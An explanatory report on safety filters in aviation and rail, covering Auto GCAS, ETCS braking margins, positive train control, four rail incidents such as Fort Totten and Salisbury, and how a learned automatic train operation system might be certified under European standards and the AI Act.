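They also interviewed 15 test pilots, who gave the absence of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system. The pilots liked the two arrowheads on their display that move together as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that the same display could encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground, using the filter as a combat tool. The test pilots had seen the system work many times, so their trust may not be typical of other pilots.

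### The service record

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This count depends on judging that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, as in the 2016 case, but harder when the pilot might have recovered in time. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

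Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that researchers flew the system for more than 141 hours, with over 1,600 automatic recoveries, before it entered service. That is about one recovery every five minutes. A participant in the last test flight saw dust rising from the desert floor as the aircraft passed and reported no nuisance activations.

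This is encouraging, but it is one person's account of one flight. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later adjustments to the path predictions and height margins, partly to make nuisance activations less likely. The laboratory's official record does not include the number of nuisance activations in service, so it is much better evidence that the system saves pilots than that it rarely disturbs them.

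Air forces evidently find the laboratory's ground collision avoidance system useful. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

Civil aircraft now have a fallback system that can land them. AIN (2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland was first activated in service in December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air that suddenly lost cabin pressure. The system engaged automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but they let it land the aircraft in Colorado.

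Human pilots were flying in all these cases. The fallback would work the same way under a learned controller, but the controller might need it far more often. Suppose a filter prevents a crash in 98% of the dives where it has to act. The remaining 2% is a small risk for a pilot who needs the filter once in a career, but a learned controller that needed it every day would crash after about 50 days on average.

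### Applying the results to trains

The car-following formula applies unchanged to virtual coupling, but its errors have different effects because trains brake much more gently than cars. The table compares a car braking at 4 m/s² with a train braking at 1 m/s², both from 30 m/s.

| | Car (m) | Train (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stopping distance | 113 | 450 |
| Added by a response one second later | 30 | 30 |
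| Added by brakes 10% weaker than assumed | 13 | 50 |

A train's safety filter depends less on reacting quickly than a car's does, and more on accurate information about braking performance. Good data on adhesion is therefore more useful to railways than experience with fast sensors and short control periods on cars.

Railways have an easier problem in other respects. A train cannot swerve, so its filter never has to choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The filter also does not have to predict whether a neighbour will change lanes, because the signalling system decides which track each train may use, whereas RSS requires assumptions about every nearby driver. However, under central control, a mistake in issuing movement authorities can endanger several trains at once, while a faulty filter in one car mainly endangers the people around it.

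The highway study's findings about training are relevant to learned controllers for virtual coupling. Trains seldom make emergency stops, so a simulator based on normal traffic would give a learned follower few examples of a leader braking hard. Engineers could add such stops to the training, as Prebet and colleagues did, but their second network shows that this may not be enough. The follower would still need a filter based on the proved distance, with the right braking rates.

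The priorities of Auto GCAS suit an aircraft better than a train. If a train's protection system can no longer determine the train's position, it can apply the brakes, and the train will usually stop safely. An aircraft has no command that is safe in every situation. An unexpected 5 g pull-up could injure the crew or put the aircraft in the path of another, so doing nothing may be the better response to a fault. A train that overruns its authority can also hit other trains, so it is hard to justify ranking convenience above protection.

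The motorsport results are relevant to manual train driving, but a train under automatic operation has no driver whose sense of control the filter could reduce. Passengers would still notice sudden braking, especially if they were standing. The finding that small, frequent corrections gave a smoother drive than rare, large ones supports using a gentle filter inside the ATO, with ETCS as a backstop. The size of the benefit would have to be measured on trains, since much of what the racing filter did was steering.

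Railways could also borrow the idea of a nuisance budget. Suppose a driver who normally brakes at 0.6 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s. The driver starts braking 333 metres before the stopping point. If braking of 1 m/s² is always available, the filter need not act until 200 metres remain. That leaves a margin of 133 metres, or almost seven seconds at 20 m/s, so the filter does not disturb a normal stop. If leaves on the rails could limit braking to 0.5 m/s², the filter must act at 400 metres. That is more than three seconds before the driver would brake, so the filter would intervene at every normal stop, even on dry rails. Better timing cannot remove this conflict, so the railway has to improve the adhesion, find out reliably where it is good, or accept that trains will brake earlier.

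## Train protection in service and the rules for approval

Designers of ATP systems already face the choice between braking early and relying on the rails for grip, because every ATP system contains an assumption about how well the train will brake. ATP has worked in ordinary traffic for far longer than any other filter described so far. The system for Washington's metro, for example, was designed in the early 1970s. ATP's service record is therefore the best available evidence of how a safety filter fails outside the laboratory.

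### How ETCS sets its margins

ETCS first prompts the driver to brake. If the train exceeds the speed ETCS permits, the warnings and brake applications described earlier begin.

ERA calculates the limits for example trains on a 1% downhill slope. None of these trains uses the service-brake limit. The table gives the distance to the stopping point at each limit.

| Train | Speed (km/h) | Prompt to brake (m) | Permitted-speed limit (m) | Emergency brake (m) |
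|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 | 7,513 | 6,763 | 6,430 |
| Three-coach passenger | 160 | 2,107 | 1,707 | 1,529 |
| Freight, faster-acting brakes | 160 | 2,961 | 2,281 | 2,103 |
| Freight, slower-acting brakes | 100 | 2,189 | 1,642 | 1,531 |

The slowest freight train needs as much distance to stop as the three-coach train does at 160 km/h, partly because its brakes take about 13 seconds to build up. The high-speed train's total includes the 1,083 metres it travels at full speed during the 13 seconds allowed for a human driver to react. For the emergency limit, ETCS assumes that the front of the train is as far forward as the measurement error allows. It also adds up to 2.6% to the high-speed train's measured speed.

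The largest margins concern the brakes. For trains of fixed make-up, ETCS calculates the deceleration it relies on as

nominal deceleration × K_dry × (K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)).

K_dry allows for variation between emergency stops on dry rails, and K_wet allows for the loss of grip on wet rails. The weight w runs from 0, which applies the whole wet-rail reduction, to 1, which ignores it. In the high-speed example, K_dry is about 0.8, K_wet is 0.893 and w is 0, so ETCS relies on about 71% of the nominal braking rate. A train with a nominal braking rate of 1 m/s² would need 280 metres instead of 200 to stop from 20 m/s on level track.

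The train operator supplies the two K factors. The infrastructure manager chooses w and the confidence level for dry rails. In this example, that confidence level leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that emergency braking is weaker than assumed. K_wet comes from tests at one standard level of reduced grip, so it does not account for every case of leaves on the rails. ERA's lower deceleration limits for slippery rails help only if someone knows that the rails are slippery.

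Poor information about the brakes also makes the prompt to brake come earlier. Trains whose make-up varies cannot store a tested braking profile, so the driver enters a single braking-power percentage, which ETCS converts into a deceleration. When ERA described the three-coach train in this way, the prompt came at 2,464 metres instead of 2,107. Better data about the train therefore saved 357 metres without any machine learning.

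ETCS makes little use of what it could observe while the train is braking, so it can intervene, as AŽD found, when a train is already going to stop short of its target. In a workshop at ERA's conference on train control, Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) asked how future versions of ETCS could take the actual deceleration into account and whether they could handle adhesion better.

### Positive train control in the United States

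Positive train control (PTC), the American form of ATP, combines satellite positioning, radio and on-board computers, and brakes the train if the driver does not. METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists the four kinds of accident it is designed to prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering work zones
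- trains running through switches (points) left in the wrong position.

Congress required PTC on 57,536 route miles. *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that the FRA had certified the systems on all of them by the end of 2020. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) puts those miles at just over 40% of the national network. Rush and Moscoso work for the Association of American Railroads, which represents the freight railroads.

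It is less clear how many accidents PTC has prevented. Rush and Moscoso report that the train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but most of that period came before railroads had finished installing PTC. The rate also includes accidents that PTC is not designed to prevent. The abstract of *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits PTC with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents, but does not separate its effect from that of other improvements. A better measure would compare the four kinds of accident that PTC is designed to prevent on the same lines before and after installation, allowing for changes in traffic.

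### Four failures

The incidents below involved different kinds of protection. Only the Cambrian line had ETCS.

| Incident | Protection on the line | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten, Washington, 2009 | ATP using track circuits, with ATO | Detection of the train ahead | 9 people killed |
| Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017 | New radio-based system, next to a line with older signalling | Protective zone around the train ahead | 37 people injured |
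| Cambrian line, Wales, 2017 | ETCS Level 2 | Temporary speed restrictions | No accident |
| Salisbury, England, 2021 | Warnings and automatic braking at fixed points only | Grip between wheel and rail | 14 people treated in hospital |

A track circuit sends an electrical signal through the rails of one block of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the receiver loses the signal and reports the block as occupied. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that faulty equipment near Fort Totten was producing a false signal that looked like the real one, so the block appeared empty while a train stood in it.

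The ATP sent speed commands only to blocks it detected as occupied. A train without a command defaulted to 0 mph, which was meant to be the safe response. The undetected train stopped, and the ATP then cleared the following train, which was driving automatically, to run at 55 mph. The following train's ATO took the lowest of three speeds, one of which was the ATP limit, so the false reading affected both systems. The trains collided less than a minute after the 55 mph command returned.

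The same fault had caused two near-collisions elsewhere on the metro in 2005. Engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB called on the metro to analyse its occupancy data in real time and raise an alarm when a train disappears from the data (METRO Magazine, 2009). Engineers can build such a check without understanding the electrical fault, because a train cannot vanish from the middle of a line.

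Singapore's new communications-based train control (CBTC) system surrounded each train with a protective "bubble" that other trains could not enter. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) explains that a particular sequence of failures removed the bubble from a train at Joo Koon station, and a second train hit the first. The supplier, Thales, had not anticipated the sequence.

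*Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) attributes the failures to running the new system on an extension while the rest of the line kept its old signalling. The driver of the second train could have pressed an emergency stop button or switched to manual driving. But neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a bubble could disappear, so they had no reason to take over until it was too late. Human supervision is a weak backup when the supervisors don't know that the protection can fail.

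In October 2017, a train on the Cambrian line in Wales passed a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where a temporary restriction limited trains to 30 km/h so that people at the crossing had enough time to see them approaching. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the error to a restart the night before.

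1. The computer that issues movement authorities detected a conflict between two of them and restarted, as its designers intended.
2. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions, because the computer kept them in memory that did not survive it.
3. A second computer should have sent the restrictions again, but the part of its program responsible had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.
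4. The same part of the program updated the signallers' screen, which therefore continued to show the restrictions as active.
5. The signallers followed the procedure and allowed trains to run again.

The designers knew that the second computer was not reliable enough on its own, so they relied on the signallers to check its work on the screen. For that check to be independent, the screen needed its own source of data. Nobody wrote this requirement down, and the programmers, who worked in a different country from the engineers who wrote the specification, probably did not know about it.

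The first three trains the next morning passed the restriction without any driver reporting a problem, and the fourth driver reported one only after passing it. ETCS supervised all four trains correctly, but against the wrong speed limits. An ATO that took its limits only from ETCS would have been unable to detect the error.

The line at Salisbury had no continuous speed supervision. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) used there applies the emergency brake if a train passes certain red signals or is going too fast at fixed locations before them. It is meant to reduce the consequences of an overrun and cannot fully protect every train at every speed.

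According to RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023), the driver braked at 86 mph (138 km/h), about 1,560 metres before a red signal. The wheels slid on leaf residue that drizzle had just made worse. TPWS commanded the emergency brake 40 seconds later, but the driver had already applied it, so this had no effect. The train passed the signal and hit another at about 52 mph (84 km/h).

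These figures imply an average deceleration of about 0.27 m/s², but stopping at the signal would have required 0.47 m/s². ETCS would not necessarily have done better. At 160 km/h, ERA's three-coach train reaches its emergency limit 1,529 metres before the stopping point. The Salisbury driver was going more slowly and braked earlier than that, so ETCS with similar brakes and settings would have intervened too late. It would have made the train brake early enough only if it had been set for much poorer grip.

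Several drivers had met slippery rails in the area that day, but none formally reported it. In 2018, the industry had narrowed what drivers must report, and the change had confused many of them. The standard method for assessing the risk at each signal was also inadequate, because it applied the same allowance for autumn conditions everywhere. Any filter that relies on reports from trains ahead would need a more dependable way to collect them.

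### Hazard rates and safety cases

Approval starts from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of dangerous failures. The specification that applied to the Cambrian line allowed ETCS two dangerous failures per billion hours for each train. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 trains each running 6,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous failure every eight years. The rate covers ETCS failing to enforce the limits it receives, but not weak brakes.

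Safety integrity levels (SIL) express how much confidence a function needs, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ETCS needs SIL 4, the highest, while the Cambrian computer that stored the speed restrictions had only SIL 2. A hazard rate makes sense for components that fail at random, but software does not wear out, and a programming error recurs whenever the same conditions do. Testing every combination of inputs is also impossible, so for software the levels prescribe a development method instead of a hazard rate.

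Three European standards describe the approval process. EN 50126 covers safety management across the life of a system. EN 50128 covers software, and its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023. EN 50129 covers the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Engineers write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and then test the code against each earlier stage. A neural network fits this process badly because no single weight corresponds to a requirement that an engineer could check.

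A safety case can cover a reusable product, a type of application or one particular installation. The Cambrian project shows how reusing a product can go wrong. Its speed-restriction system came from a French high-speed line that was still under development. The independent assessor asked for evidence that the French version had been fully assessed. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, replied that there was no product safety case because the French client had not required one, and provided a review of the French system as a whole.

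The French line later switched to memory that survives a restart, which would have prevented the Welsh incident. Neither the assessor nor Network Rail, which owns the Welsh line, knew about the change. A learned controller approved on one railway and copied to another would raise the same problem, especially if its developers continued to retrain it.

### Why a learned ATO might need little certification

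ETCS was built to supervise human drivers, whose behaviour cannot be verified mathematically. It works from the train's measured motion, so safety should not depend on whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network requested the acceleration. If the ATO commanded full power all the way to a red signal, ETCS would still stop the train.

Engineers could then retrain the network without reopening the safety case for ETCS. This argument holds only if ETCS is independent of the ATO, meaning that the ATO cannot change the data or software ETCS uses or delay its calculations. EN 50129 requires designers to look for single faults that could defeat two functions at once, but the Cambrian designers missed one even though their safety argument depended on there being none.

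### Where that argument falls short

**Each extra emergency stop is another chance for the train to brake less strongly than ETCS assumes.** ERA's confidence level applies to each stop, and for the three-coach train on dry rails it leaves a one in 100 million chance of weaker braking. Suppose a human driver triggers the emergency brake once in 10,000 hours and a badly trained ATO triggers it once an hour. The ATO's stops would then involve weaker braking than assumed ten times per billion hours, five times the allowance for dangerous failures of ETCS itself. The human driver's rate would be 10,000 times lower.

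Not every shortfall would lead to a collision, since ETCS has other margins. But on slippery rails a shortfall is much more likely, and nobody has a reliable figure for how likely. The operator would therefore have to show how often a learned ATO causes ETCS to intervene, which means testing its driving even if the ATO has no safety function. Emergency stops can also injure standing passengers.

**The ATO and ATP can share a fault.** At Fort Totten, both relied on the same track circuits. On a train, both may rely on the same measurements of speed and position, and they always rely on the same wheels and rails. The ATO can even cause an error in the ATP's speed measurement. RAIB notes that the recorder on the Salisbury train measured speed from the rotation of one wheelset, so it showed too low a speed when that wheelset slid. If an ATO braked hard enough to make the wheels slide, an ATP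 with only that kind of sensor would underestimate the train's speed.

ATP does not supervise every hazard. ETCS does not detect people on the track, and PTC is designed to prevent four types of accident, none of which involves a car on a level crossing. An ordinary platform stop can also be hazardous if the doors open while part of the train is outside the station. The driver of the train that was struck at Fort Totten had chosen manual driving to stop further forward than the ATO's marker for six-car trains, and so be sure that the whole train was inside the station before the doors opened. If a learned ATO stops in the wrong place, some other system has to keep the doors closed.

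**A new filter may also need certification.** If a railway adds a projection filter inside the ATO and ETCS still supervises the train with its normal margins, an error in the filter causes delay or harsh braking but does not remove the protection. But if the railway uses the filter to justify shorter gaps between trains or smaller braking margins, the filter's software performs a safety function and needs the corresponding integrity level.

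The safety case for a filter that solves an optimisation problem would include showing that the solver always finishes in time and correctly recognises when no safe command exists. As in certified control, designers can instead leave the solver unverified and certify a small program that checks each answer and applies the brakes if the check fails. A filter that enforces only a single limit on acceleration can clip the command and needs no solver. Like an unverified solver, a network that proposes commands can stay outside the safety case, but the case must cover any network that the filter relies on to estimate the braking rate or determine that the track is clear.

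### Learned driving in service and in law

Published work on learned train driving describes simulations and trials, and does not show that a learned controller drives any train in passenger service as of late 2026. The automatic trains already carrying passengers are not evidence of learned control, because automatic train operation (ATO) can work entirely with conventional programs.

Adaptive controllers are harder to rule out. An ATO that adjusts its braking commands based on how the train responded at earlier stops would count as adaptive. The supplier chooses the driving algorithm and need not publish it. The European specification neither forbids a learned algorithm nor provides a special route for approving one.

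The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. The directive on rail interoperability is one of these laws. The Act applies most of its high-risk duties to such rail systems only indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take those duties into account when it writes new rail rules under the directive.

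Under the Act, safety components include parts with a safety function and parts whose failure would endanger people. A supplier could argue that a learned ATO under full ETCS supervision is neither. That argument would be much weaker for a camera system that determines whether the track is clear, or for a learned filter that replaces part of ETCS.

EU rail law also has a common method for assessing significant changes to a railway. The organisation making the change can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body reviews the assessment. For a learned ATO, the obvious comparison is with a conventional ATO on the same line under the same ETCS settings. The operator would have to compare how often each triggers the emergency brake, including in autumn,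 and how accurately each stops at platforms.
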